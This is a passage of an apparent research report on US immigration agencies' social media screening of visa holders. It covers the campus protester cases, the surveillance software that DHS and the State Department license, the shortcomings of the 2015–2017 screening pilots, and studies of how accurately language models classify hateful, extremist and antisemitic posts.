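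HSI had more information in some other cases. Yunseo Chung, a green card holder, faced charges including trespass and obstruction after a campus demonstration. Officials alleged that Mohsen Mahdawi, another green card holder, had told protesters to push pro-Israel students and had written a poem praising a woman who took part in a 1978 massacre in Israel. Even so, Armstrong told Rubio that Homeland Security had identified no ground except foreign policy for deporting either of them. An immigration judge also dismissed Mahdawi's case, but the Justice Department's appeals board revived it in spring 2026, according to the ACLU's *28(j) Letter Regarding Board of Immigration Appeals Decision in Petitioner's Case* (2026).

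### What could count as support for terrorism

Hatch's analysts had to look for protesters who were "supporting terrorist organizations", but nobody defined the phrase for them. When asked for his own definition, Hatch said it ranged from making statements in support of a terrorist leader to giving money.

In testimony quoted in the Knight Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*, Armstrong went further and said the law on endorsing terrorism could cover the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", which he understood as a call for genocide. He said a call for an arms embargo on Israel "could be" covered, and when the lawyer asked about limiting military aid, he answered, "In my opinion, yes." He was answering hypothetical questions, and the plaintiffs selected the published excerpts. But he was also the official who approved visa cancellations, and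 members of Congress argue for limits on military aid.

His account of antisemitism was similarly broad. He could recall no guidance on the term and relied on what he called a common understanding in American culture. When Young asked him to state it, he included unjustified views of Israel that result from hatred. He added that people who say they oppose only Israel are sometimes hiding their hostility to Jews. That is true of some people, but it gives an officer no way to tell from a post which critics are hiding something. The State Department did have a written definition on its website, which said that criticism of Israel similar to that levelled at any other country is not antisemitic. Under that definition, Öztürk's article, which called for divestment over the conduct of a war, would be hard to classify as antisemitic.

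### The government's justification

Rubio mainly argued that an official who can refuse a visa can also revoke it. No consulate would give a visa to an applicant who announced that she supported Hamas and planned to occupy university buildings, he said, so the government may remove her if it learns this later. He said that visas are a privilege, that the policy concerned conduct and its effects rather than opinions, and that the great majority of foreign students had nothing to fear. Government witnesses all denied that there was a policy of deporting people for their ideology. Armstrong said that attacks like those of 11 September 2001, the Boston Marathon bombing and a recent firebombing in Colorado follow "if we get this wrong".

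Rubio's example fits Öztürk badly, because nothing in her file connected her to Hamas or to an occupied building. When a reporter asked whether she had done any of the things he listed, Rubio replied that the activities presented to him met his standard, which he now described as being "supportive of movements that run counter to the foreign policy" of the United States. That standard is much broader than his example. Troy Edgar, the deputy secretary of Homeland Security, broadened it further in an NPR interview about Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University. If Khalil had written on his visa form that he was coming to protest, Edgar said, "We would have never let him into the country."

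The argument also depends on admission making no difference, but Young held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. The government has appealed that ruling. As for Armstrong's warning, the five files describe no planned attack, and HSI had moved analysts out of its counter-terrorism unit to compile them.

### Continuous vetting

Rubio's reasoning applies to everyone who holds a visa, and in August 2025 the State Department said all 55 million were subject to "continuous vetting". If Ana Souza gets her work visa, officials can keep looking for reasons to cancel it for as long as it lasts. Much of this vetting probably consists of automatic alerts from police and immigration databases, the system described in the February cable. Such alerts can cover millions of people far more easily than officers can read their posts.

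Most cancellations seem to start with such alerts. Rubio said in April 2025 that most of the student cases arose from offences such as drunk driving. In August the department counted more than 6,000 cancelled student visas, about 4,000 of them for breaking the law and 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism. By January 2026 it put the total for all visas since Trump's return to office at more than 100,000, including those of about 8,000 students. None of these figures shows how many cancellations were based on online posts.

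In October 2025 the department announced that it had cancelled the visas of six people, including a Brazilian and a German, over their comments on the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It accused them of celebrating his death and published extracts from what they had written. None of the six cases concerned Israel or a terrorist organisation, and the department did not accuse the six of any offence. Mocking a murder is poor evidence that a person will hurt others.

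### What is known about the use of AI

The claim that AI chose the targets goes back to one news report. On 6 March 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI-assisted reviews of student accounts as a search for sympathy with terrorists after the Hamas attack. A post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for cancelling a visa. Axios relied on unnamed officials, one of whom said it would be "negligent" to ignore public information that AI tools could find. The article did not identify the software or explain how it would judge a post. It also described checks that need no AI, such as searching the records of 100,000 foreign students for arrests and suspensions.

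Others have since repeated the claim with more confidence than the Axios report supports. Benjamin's opinion describes Catch and Revoke as a programme that would use AI and calls Khan Suri one of its first targets. But the passage is background, its wording matches the Axios article, and the court did not need to decide whether it was true. Amnesty International alleges that tools from the companies Babel Street and Palantir play a key role in identifying people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is more careful. It also describes AI reviews of accounts but notes that the programme's full scope "remains unclear".

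Young's account of how officials chose and judged the five people does not mention AI. It describes activists' websites, lists from senior officials, analysts writing reports, and memos sent between officials. Hatch's explanation for the Tiger Team also suggests manual work, since he feared that a few analysts would need six months to get through 5,000 names. The trial record does not rule out AI elsewhere in the programme, because the government withheld some evidence as privileged and the five were a small fraction of the people it investigated. For Khan Suri and Öztürk, though, the documents show that people took every step from the website to the arrest.

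## The social media monitoring software that US immigration agencies license

ICE had already bought software that collects and rates social media posts when analysts at HSI, which is part of ICE, compiled their dossiers on campus protesters in March 2025. In September 2023 it signed contracts for two such programs, Fivecast ONYX ($4.2 million) and Cobwebs ($3.3 million). Young's account of the five cases mentions neither program, and most of the government's purchases likewise leave it unclear whom the agency checked.

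UAW's complaint lists the contracts, mostly from federal spending records. The latest it gives for each agency are:

| Program | Main function | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | Finding accounts | $48,500, May 2025 | ICE: $90,354, September 2025 |
| Skopenow | Finding accounts | $513,251, September 2021 | ICE: $19,500, August 2024 |
| Babel X | Searching and translating | September 2021, value not given | None currently listed |
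| NexusXplore | Searching and translating | None listed | CBP: $194,757, December 2025 |
| ONYX (Fivecast) | Rating risk and emotion | None listed | ICE: $4.2 million, September 2023; airport security agency: $1.3 million, August 2024; CBP: $215,541, September 2025 |
| Cobwebs and Tangles (Penlink) | Rating risk and emotion | None listed | ICE: $2.3 million, September 2025 |
| Dataminr | Watching posts in bulk | $2.8 million, September 2025 | CBP: $656,249, May 2025 |
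| Zignal Labs | Watching posts in bulk | None listed | ICE: five-year licence, 2025 |

### Finding a person's accounts

ShadowDragon promotes SocialNet as a way to search data from social platforms, chat rooms and forums. The news site 404 Media obtained a list of more than 200 sites that the company covers, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Bluesky.

According to its marketing, Skopenow produces a "Social Media and Online Investigative Report" on a named person, picking out posts by keyword and identifying behaviour in photographs. The report resembles those that Ferretly sells to employers.

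If a consular officer used these programs on Ana Souza, they would help most in finding accounts she left off her form. The officer already has her Instagram handle, but a forum account under another name is harder to find by hand.

### Searching and translating posts

Babel X is unusually well documented because CBP had to describe it to privacy officials. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, which Vice obtained through a freedom of information request, covers a pilot at CBP's National Targeting Center.

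Babel X lets an analyst search more than 52 social media platforms, millions of web addresses and the dark web by name, username, email address, phone number or keyword. An English search term can return results in any of more than 200 languages. Results include posts and images, and sometimes a person's employment history or the place where they posted. The program can also sort results by topic and sentiment. Analysts may save lists of terms used by "bad actors" and review the matches.

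CBP wrote that it mainly looked up phone numbers, email addresses and usernames to find "confirmatory or derogatory information". It now wants to require ESTA travellers to provide these details, among others.

Translation errors can affect which posts a cross-language search returns. A search for "kill" could return the Brazilian student's post about skipping class, and an analyst who doesn't read Portuguese would then have to rely on the translation.

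Babel X stores the queries forever. CBP keeps the results for 75 years if it links them to a person as derogatory or confirming information. It says it never acts on Babel X alone. According to the complaint, DHS contracts for the program go back to at least 2017, but none are currently listed. The State Department's contract could run until September 2026 if the department used its option to extend. According to Immigration Impact's description of DHS's 2024 AI inventory, CBP uses Babel to collect and analyse social media content about specific travellers.

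CBP also licenses NexusXplore, which DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists as the "Open Source and Social Media Analysis" tool. It detects and translates text and recognises objects in images, so the analyst does not have to run several separate searches. It can also find accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know about. The analyst then compares these with government databases to look for more derogatory information. CBP has used the program since January 2025.

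### Scoring risk, sentiment and emotion

ONYX, made by the Australian company Fivecast, collects and rates posts. According to 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, which draws on a Fivecast product overview, a user starts with keywords, an account or a file of data. The program can collect everything available from an account and map the owner's connections. It searches the material for "risk terms and phrases" in several languages, recognises objects in images and video, and charts anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time.

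These are the seller's claims. Fivecast demonstrated its software on the Boogaloo movement, a far-right paramilitary group in the United States, starting with phrases such as "civil war 2". The movement is easier to detect than hostility to American culture, because its members share a distinctive vocabulary.

Even when the labels are correct, emotion charts also don't show what an emotion is about. ONYX might record Ana's caption about the police slogan as a rise in disgust, but an officer could not tell from the chart whether the slogan or the police had disgusted her.

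Users can teach the program new concepts, but this takes work. A Fivecast adviser told an audience that a colleague had spent "a huge amount of time" training it to recognise the painkiller oxycontin, partly from pictures of pills. People agree much less about what counts as hostility than about what a pill looks like.

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, called such tools "junk science". CBP replied that DHS uses technology within its legal authority and is committed to protecting privacy and civil rights. Fivecast did not comment. CBP spent about $3.4 million on the company's software between 2019 and 2022.

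Penlink, which acquired Cobwebs in 2023, sells ICE a similar product called Tangles. According to 404 Media reporting cited in the complaint, Tangles can try to identify faces in a picture, analyse the sentiment of someone's posts and put accounts on a watch list. Penlink also advertises automatic detection of "potential threats". *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes an October notice that ICE plans to buy a single platform from Penlink to hold wiretaps, call records, financial records and social media data. HSI's criminal investigators would question its AI assistant in plain English. The notice does not give a price.

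### Watching posts in bulk

Software from Dataminr and Zignal Labs can monitor the stream of posts without starting from a named person. Dataminr alerts customers to events as they unfold and, according to its website, uses more than 50 of its own language and multimodal models. DHS describes Dataminr's purpose as "situational awareness", but according to a DHS procurement notice, users can also search for information about particular people.

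In its brochure, Zignal claims to analyse more than eight billion posts a day and provide "curated detection feeds". At that volume, a filter that wrongly flagged one post in a million would produce 8,000 false positives a day. HSI holds the licence, which Schwenk (2025) reported in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, seven months after HSI's dossiers on Khan Suri and Öztürk.

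ICE has kept expanding this kind of monitoring, though mostly to follow its critics. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new contract with Hootsuite that includes AI monitoring, image recognition and analysis of older posts. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at Berkeley, which found that the government had sought contractors to supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". ICE says the purpose is to identify threats to its operations. An applicant who criticised ICE could appear in such a summary, but the reporting does not connect these summaries to decisions on applications.

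### Platform rules and how vendors get the data

The large platforms have long had rules against this use of their data. Twitter (now X) told developers in 2016 that they could not let police or anyone else use its data for surveillance. Facebook announced in March 2017 that developers could not use its data to provide surveillance tools.

These rules mainly restrict companies that take data through the platforms' official channels. A vendor can copy public pages without permission, and the platform then has to detect and block the copying or go to court. Vendors and their customers can also open accounts under invented names. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed about 200 accounts that it said Cobwebs and its customers operated. Meta accused the customers of using the accounts to get into closed groups and trick people into revealing information. Cobwebs said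 it acted within the law. ICE signed its $3.3 million contract with the company less than two years later.

ICE values access that does not depend on a platform's cooperation. In a 2022 document justifying a purchase, quoted in the complaint, it said SocialNet's "persistent access to Facebook and Twitter" was of "the utmost importance".

Privacy settings block collection more effectively than developer rules do, because software that copies public pages cannot read a locked profile. The State Department's order to open profiles removes that protection. Once Ana makes her Instagram account public for the consulate, any vendor that copies public pages can collect it, even if the consular officer uses no software.

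### Whether agencies use the software on applicants

The best evidence that agencies have used this software on applicants comes from CBP. In its privacy analysis of Babel X, CBP stated that it would use the pilot to look for information about travellers, "persons seeking benefits" and persons of interest. "Benefits" is the government's usual word for visas, permits and immigration status. Privacy officials also listed the ESTA records notice among those covering the pilot. The pilot therefore seems to have covered ESTA applicants, although the document does not show how many CBP searched for.

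The inventory entry for NexusXplore gives its purpose as finding threats and "admissibility concerns", and says officers may use it to identify travellers for further inspection, which happens at the border. Ana could get her visa from a consular officer who had only used a search engine, then land in Miami, where a CBP officer decides whether to admit her.

The evidence conflicts on whether CBP uses ONYX and Dataminr for vetting. In 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*, CBP said that "neither tool is used for vetting or travel application processing". Yet CBP mentioned "vetting capabilities" in its 2023 work statement for ONYX, and wrote in its Dataminr work statement that analysts' research informs vetting. CBP may have meant that it does not use these tools for routine checks on applications, but does use them on travellers it already suspects. That would fit its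 earlier statement that it analyses information on travellers it believes may be dangerous. CBP did not explain the discrepancy, and its denial did not cover Babel X.

The complaint also cites an April 2025 NBC News report about tools managed by CBP's targeting and vetting centres. According to NBC, DHS was using them to search the social media histories of about 1.5 million foreign students for grounds to revoke visas. The report supports the unions' account of large-scale checks on visa holders, but it does not show how many accounts DHS actually searched.

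There is less evidence about the State Department. The contracts in the complaint name the department but not the office that uses the software, and some of the software has obvious uses outside visa work. Dataminr's alerts, for example, could warn an embassy of a riot nearby. The $48,500 paid for SocialNet looks more like the cost of equipping a small investigative team than visa officers around the world, but this is weak evidence because the price does not show how many people could log in.

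An agency that licenses monitoring software may still use people to read posts. In October 2025, ICE asked companies how they would staff two new teams of analysts to search social media and compile dossiers, and how they would use AI to help.

### What the federal AI inventories record

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the lists have been incomplete and some entries appear late. Lawfare reports, from records released in a lawsuit, that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been operating for a year before the inventory listed it as in use, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

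The State Department (2025) listed "topic modeling" of news articles and social media posts in an inventory archived in January 2025. The program groups texts by their most frequent words. The entry falls under public diplomacy, and its description does not mention visas.

Immigration agencies use language models, but the documented uses don't involve judging posts. USCIS has used one to train refugee officers, according to Just Security. A language model could also be part of a commercial product without having its own inventory entry. Dataminr's entry describes awareness of social media and news, while the company's website advertises dozens of models.

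The inventories contain even less information about accuracy. Contractors supplied most of the tools in DHS's 2024 inventory, and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of those entries included any information about performance. DHS also asked for more time to meet federal safeguards for Babel and ONYX, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*.

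In the 2025 inventory, CBP marked NexusXplore's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as "in-progress", although the tool was already in use. CBP gave no error rate. It acknowledged that the AI might mislabel an object, and relied on officers to review every result. It also reported that the tool involved no personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with its use for finding people's phone numbers and email addresses. CBP listed an appeal process, but Tech Policy Press found in its analysis of an earlier inventory that DHS did not notify people when it had used AI on them, which would make it hard for travellers to appeal.

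DHS published an update in July 2026 that generally filled in the missing risk sections for high-impact tools. FedScoop found that CBP had downgraded a mobile identity app for travellers without giving a reason and had deleted the risk information it had previously published. FedScoop did not discuss the social media programs. OMB had told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact tool that did not meet the requirements by 3 April. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened between April and July to tools with no safeguards on record. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

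## Official tests of social media screening, from 2015 onward

The lack of accuracy figures in the AI inventories continues a pattern about ten years old. DHS has run pilots of social media screening since 2014, and it expanded them after 2 December 2015, when Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Malik had entered the country on a fiancée visa without any check of her social media. According to the website of Hacking Law Practice, an immigration law firm, the day after the attack Facebook found a post on her page pledging allegiance to the leader of Islamic State.

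On 15 December, 25 senators asked DHS to check visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. The New York Times had reported that one of the attackers "talked openly on social media" about violent jihad. According to *Media Food Chain*, by Media Matters, a group that criticises conservative media, FBI director James Comey found no evidence for this. DHS responded to the senators by setting up a task force, whose first priority was a USCIS pilot.

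### What the department tested

DHS blacked out many details of the pilots, including how many people it checked. Some of the missing details appear in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion* (Taylor and Rodriguez, 2016), a memo to the homeland security secretary from the department's intelligence chief and the director of USCIS.

| Start | Agency | Applicants | Method | Published result |
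|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | USCIS | Some Iraqi and Syrian refugees | Search software and manual checks | Little activity on the platforms the software could search |
| December 2015 | USCIS | People with fiancé(e) visas seeking green cards | Three methods, described below | Blacked out |
| April 2016 | USCIS | More refugees, who volunteered their usernames | Software from DARPA, a military research agency, and manual checks | Manual checks found accounts better |
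| August 2016 | ICE | Temporary-visa applicants | Software, used during the application and afterwards | None when inspectors looked |

Records that USCIS (2020) released to the ACLU describe the fiancé(e) pilot's methods. Officers searched social media sites by hand, used one commercial program's scores to choose cases for manual review, and used another to filter posts by location and keyword. Comparing the three methods was a sensible way to find out which worked. USCIS called the looser refugee pilot an "open-ended exploration with very flexible research parameters".

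That is defensible for a first attempt, since USCIS had never screened social media on a large scale. But the agency was already expanding its screening. Taylor and Rodriguez reported on 1 April 2016, two months before USCIS drafted its review of the DARPA software, that officers were manually checking Facebook as a regular part of vetting Syrian refugees.

### Why the inspector general could not judge the results

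The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) inspected the pilots between July and October 2016. In *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), it concluded that the agencies had not decided what would count as success. The inspectors had planned a broader study of the department's screening policies, but narrowed it after discovering this. They could not assess the pilots' procedures because nobody had written any.

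USCIS rejected the DARPA software tested in the April 2016 pilot because of its low "match confidence". The accounts the software returned did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check them by hand. However, USCIS had not set a benchmark for what level of confidence would be good enough.

In the December 2015 refugee pilot, USCIS counted how many people had confirmed, likely or unconfirmed accounts, or none. Those counts alone could not show how well the software found accounts, because that depends on how many refugees used social media. Finding confirmed accounts for 30 out of 100 refugees, for example, would be a poor result if 80 of them used social media and an excellent one if only 30 did. ICE had chosen some things to measure in its own pilot but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the pilot worked.

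DHS agreed to develop clearer objectives and standards. It also argued that when the task force began, neither companies nor the government could screen social media on a large scale. The inspectors accepted that DHS had made progress, but called its planned corrections "partially responsive". A contractor had tested the software using many performance measures, but the inspectors received the results in January 2017, too late for their analysis.

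The review therefore leaves open whether screening works, but it shows that DHS had no basis for saying that it did, even though DHS planned to build a department-wide programme on these pilots. When the review became public on 10 March 2017, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the Trump administration planned to "vastly expand" searches of visa applicants' accounts.

### What the early checks found

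The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some 'Extreme Vetting' of Muslims Before Trump* drew on 63 pages of internal USCIS papers, which give some idea of the tests' results. As of November 2016, USCIS had not refused anyone "solely or primarily" because of social media. Posts had suggested lines of inquiry in a small number of cases. When USCIS refused an application, the reasons came from routine checks, interviews or other sources.

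The work was expensive because people had to read the posts. USCIS employed 20 full-time staff on it at a cost of about $3 million a year. Staff costs were $48.70 per refugee application, nearly three times the figure for an FBI name or fingerprint check. None of the commercial tools that USCIS tried could extract meaningful content from Facebook because of the site's technical restrictions. USCIS also had no guidelines on what in a post counted as a sign of a national security threat.

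The court exhibit that contains Taylor and Rodriguez's memo also includes a table of results, which lists 17 yes, 2,474 no and 8 maybe under "Derogatory Found". If each entry is one person, officers found derogatory information on about 0.7% of them. The table has no date or title, so it is impossible to tell which programme it came from, and "derogatory" could mean anything from support for a terrorist group to a suspicious photograph.

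Draft USCIS guidance from October 2017 lists a username that refers to violence as potentially derogatory. It also says that officers would often receive posts that nobody could clearly attribute to the applicant. Officers were to ask the applicant about the account and, if the applicant credibly said it belonged to someone else, about the applicant's relationship with that person. An applicant wrongly linked to a stranger's account could therefore face questions about the stranger.

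### The plan to predict who would contribute or commit crimes

In July 2017 ICE held an event for companies interested in a contract for what it called the Extreme Vetting Initiative. Human Rights Watch (2017), which opposed the plan, quotes ICE as wanting to automate and centralise its manual vetting with methods including machine learning. The software would estimate each applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society", according to ICE documents quoted by EFF (2017). It would also assess whether the applicant intended to commit criminal or terrorist acts after entering the United States.

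The Intercept's *Trump's Extreme Vetting Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants* (2017) reported that 54 specialists in computing, engineering and mathematics had written to the government with "grave concerns". The specialists argued that no computation can objectively measure a person's contribution to society.

Predictions of crime and terrorism are different, because a conviction or an attack would eventually show whether they were right. But very few applicants have become terrorists, so developers would have had too few examples to train a classifier. The software would probably have learned to detect something more common, such as strong language about American foreign policy.

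The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote in 2018 that the contractor would also have to produce 10,000 investigative leads a year. This quota sets the number of leads before anyone knows how many security threats there are. Many leads would presumably have concerned people who had overstayed their visas. But if 100 of the people screened were security threats and the software found all of them, only 1% of the leads would concern a threat.

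ICE dropped the automated prediction in 2018 and planned instead to spend $100 million on a programme in which about 180 people would monitor visitors' posts. A human monitor can recognise a joke or a quotation more reliably than the software of that time could, but still needs to know what to look for.

### The intelligence review of visa applicants' identifiers

On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden ordered a review of how social media identifiers were used in visa vetting and how well this worked. By then, the State Department had been collecting them from almost all visa applicants for about a year and a half. The Knight Institute sued for records of the review and posted them under the title *The Biden administration's review of the use of social media identifiers*.

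The National Counterterrorism Center, an intelligence body that helps to screen applicants, concluded that using social media identifiers had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems". In April 2021 an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence worried by email that this wording would "reflect a negative perspective" on the identifiers' usefulness, and noted that campaign groups planned to obtain the report. The officials on the email chain then discussed "recrafting the language". The administration finished the report in October 2021 but was still refusing to release it in 2023, when the institute published the emails in *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*.

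The records do not fully support the institute's description of the policy as "totally ineffective". The centre was describing only its own screening of certain groups, whose names the government blacked out. If that screening mostly compares applicants' details with intelligence files, a username will help only when it already appears in one. A consular officer who reads an applicant's posts might still learn something. Even so, the centre's account is the best public evidence from inside the government on whether collecting identifiers helps, and the emails suggest that officials did not welcome it.

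### No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026

No inspector general, auditor or agency appears to have published an evaluation of social media screening since it expanded in 2025. The closest work covers other subjects. In *Written Questions for Deputy Inspector General Craig Adelman*, Adelman (2026) told senators that DHS's inspector general was auditing the repeat vetting of Afghans admitted after the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, repeated its 2022 finding that the USCIS fraud directorate had not evaluated whether its antifraud work was effective. The same directorate ran the USCIS pilots. DHS agreed to GAO's recommendation to conduct such evaluations.

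When USCIS asked to collect social media identifiers from its own applicants in 2025, commenters objected that earlier pilots had produced nothing useful. USCIS's reply to that objection did not mention the pilots and repeated that posts could expose fraud and threats.

### The case for screening

Criminal and intelligence databases contain only people the authorities have already noticed. A person with no record who supports a terrorist group may reveal it only in posts. The San Bernardino attack shows how much harm one such person can do, and a government might reasonably accept many fruitless searches to prevent a similar attack.

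The absence of refusals in 2016 is also weaker evidence against screening than it looks. Under the 2017 draft guidance, officers were meant to use social media to develop questions, and generally not as the sole basis for a decision. If a post led to a question that exposed a lie, the officer would probably record the lie as the reason for refusal. In one example from the guidance, an applicant testifies that he has never used a weapon but appears in photographs firing one.

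Posts can also help honest applicants by confirming their identity and supporting their claims, according to USCIS's *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s)* (2025). The pilots tested software from 2015 and 2016. Today's language models translate and interpret posts far better, so their failures are poor evidence about current tools.

The argument for screening lacks an example of it working. Malik's pledge came to light only after the attack, and without earlier public posts a check at the visa stage would probably have found nothing. The released records of the pilots do not describe any applicant whom officials first recognised as a threat from a post, although the blacked-out passages could. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* accepts that social media contains useful information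 but warns that a terrorist asked to list their accounts may give an incomplete or false list.

### What a sound test would measure

A test of account matching needs applicants whose accounts are already known. In the April 2016 pilot, refugees had volunteered their usernames, so USCIS could have hidden these from the software, run it on names and other details, and checked its matches against them. For example, if an applicant had five accounts and the software proposed four, three of them correct, its precision would be 75% and it would have missed two accounts. Volunteers are not trying to hide their accounts, so the test should also include staff who pose as applicants with concealed accounts.

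Tests should measure how many confirmed threats or frauds officials would have missed without social media. One way is to assign applications at random, so that half get the usual checks and half get a social media check as well. Evaluators should decide beforehand what counts as confirmation, such as a forged document, an admission or a conviction, and should not accept an officer's "derogatory" label as enough.

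If the usual checks find fraud in 2% of applications and checking social media raises this to 2.7%, a trial would need roughly 7,300 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the standard 5% significance level. USCIS expects that many applications in less than two days. The assumed gain is about the same size as the 0.7% in the unlabelled table.

No such trial could measure attacks prevented, because deadly attackers are too rare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that one deadly terrorist got through for every 379 million decisions to admit a foreigner between 2002 and 2016, according to Government Executive, a magazine for federal officials. Officials who justify screening by the attacks it might stop are therefore relying on judgement, since a trial can measure only the other benefits and the drawbacks of screening.

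Wrong refusals are the hardest outcome to measure, because nobody sees what a refused applicant would have done if admitted. Evaluators could have a second panel, including native speakers of the applicants' languages, review a random sample of refusals alongside the applicants' explanations, and count how often the panel disagreed. They should also count the delays to harmless applicants. USCIS could begin with its own files. The 2017 draft guidance told officers who showed an applicant a damaging post to take a sworn statement in reply, and the share of replies that changed the outcome would give a rough idea of how often the first reading was wrong.

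## How accurately AI classifies hateful, extremist and political posts

No figure has been published for how often software judged posts correctly in the DHS pilots, but researchers outside government have tested the same task many times. They compare the software's labels with labels people gave the same posts. Besides precision, they usually report recall, the share of posts deserving a flag that got one. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high.

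Software may label a post differently than people do because it misreads the post, for example by taking a quotation for the writer's own opinion, or because it applies a different standard for what counts as hateful. Better models can reduce misreading, but people still have to choose the standard.

### Test sets and ordinary posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled the posts by hand under Bluesky's rules, then gave the models the posts and the rules. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already marked as breaking its rules, the four best models had a precision of 87% or 88% and a recall of at least 96%. On 1,000 posts picked at random, their precision fell to between 31% and 55%, and their recall to between 58%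 and 67%.

The models did worse on the random posts mainly because only about 27 of them broke the rules. Gemini 3.5, the most accurate model, found about 18 of these and flagged about 15 harmless posts. GPT-5.6 found about 16 and flagged about 35 harmless posts. Bluesky's rules also cover nudity, so these figures do not measure hate speech alone.

*HateDay*, an earlier study by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), found a much wider gap. Its annotators labelled 240,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and judged 0.7% of them hateful. The study scored models by average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test particular skills, but 9.4% on the real tweets. Many errors involved tweets that were rude but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best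 models rated most hateful.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers could run only small language models. Newer models do better. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that language models matched the decisions of Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 98% of posts, compared with 71% to 73% in earlier work. On rudeness, the models agreed with human moderators about as often as the moderators agreed with each other. The models almost never flagged a harmless post as threatening or intolerant, but all but two of them, one of which was GPT-5, missed substantially more real cases of threats and intolerance than of rudeness. A government looking for threats would care most about those misses.

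### Whether different models give the same verdict

An applicant's result could also depend on which company's model the screener uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. A typical hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and sometimes a call to act. Seven systems rated the sentences from 0 to 1. The average rating for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity checker, to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

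These averages overstate the disagreement somewhat, because companies choose different cut-offs. Mistral's service flagged sentences it rated above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. But the cut-offs do not explain all of the disagreement. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. Because 0.42 is barely above OpenAI's cut-off, its service probably let through many sentences that Mistral's flagged.

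The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences. Those praising "alt-right members" averaged 0.96 on Mistral's service and 0.00 on GPT-4o. Neither result is necessarily an error. Mistral's service seems to have treated praise for the group as the offence, while GPT-4o judged the wording. Immigration officers face a similar choice when deciding whether a kind word about a member of a banned organisation counts as support for the organisation.

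Fasching and Lelkes tested models from 2024 on artificial sentences. Majumdar and colleagues tested two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on real posts. The two models usually chose the same label for posts that Bluesky had already marked. Their agreement on these was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was higher on the other posts. When they differed, Gemma 4 often called a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 called it safe and cited the exceptions.

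Taking a vote among several models would catch some mistakes, but models tend to make the same ones. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on the 3,728 HateCheck sentences, and each averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences. All four got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. These shared errors clustered on abuse aimed at one person, which the models tended to count as hate speech and the benchmark did not. In these cases, a vote would not have corrected the errors because the models were applying the same broader standard.

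### Quotation, irony and criticism

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, which Trump's January 2025 order adopted. The best model reached an F1 of 0.66 with a prompt that told it to check whether the author was being sarcastic, quoting someone or raising awareness.

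The researchers studied 260 tweets that all eight models misclassified. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes had misled the models in 28% of them. Quotations and news reports made up another 25%, opinions 21% and sarcasm 6%. Spelling alone caused some mistakes. The models flagged a post about the baseball player Kiké Hernández because his first name resembles a slur, and another in which the writer had mistyped "likes".

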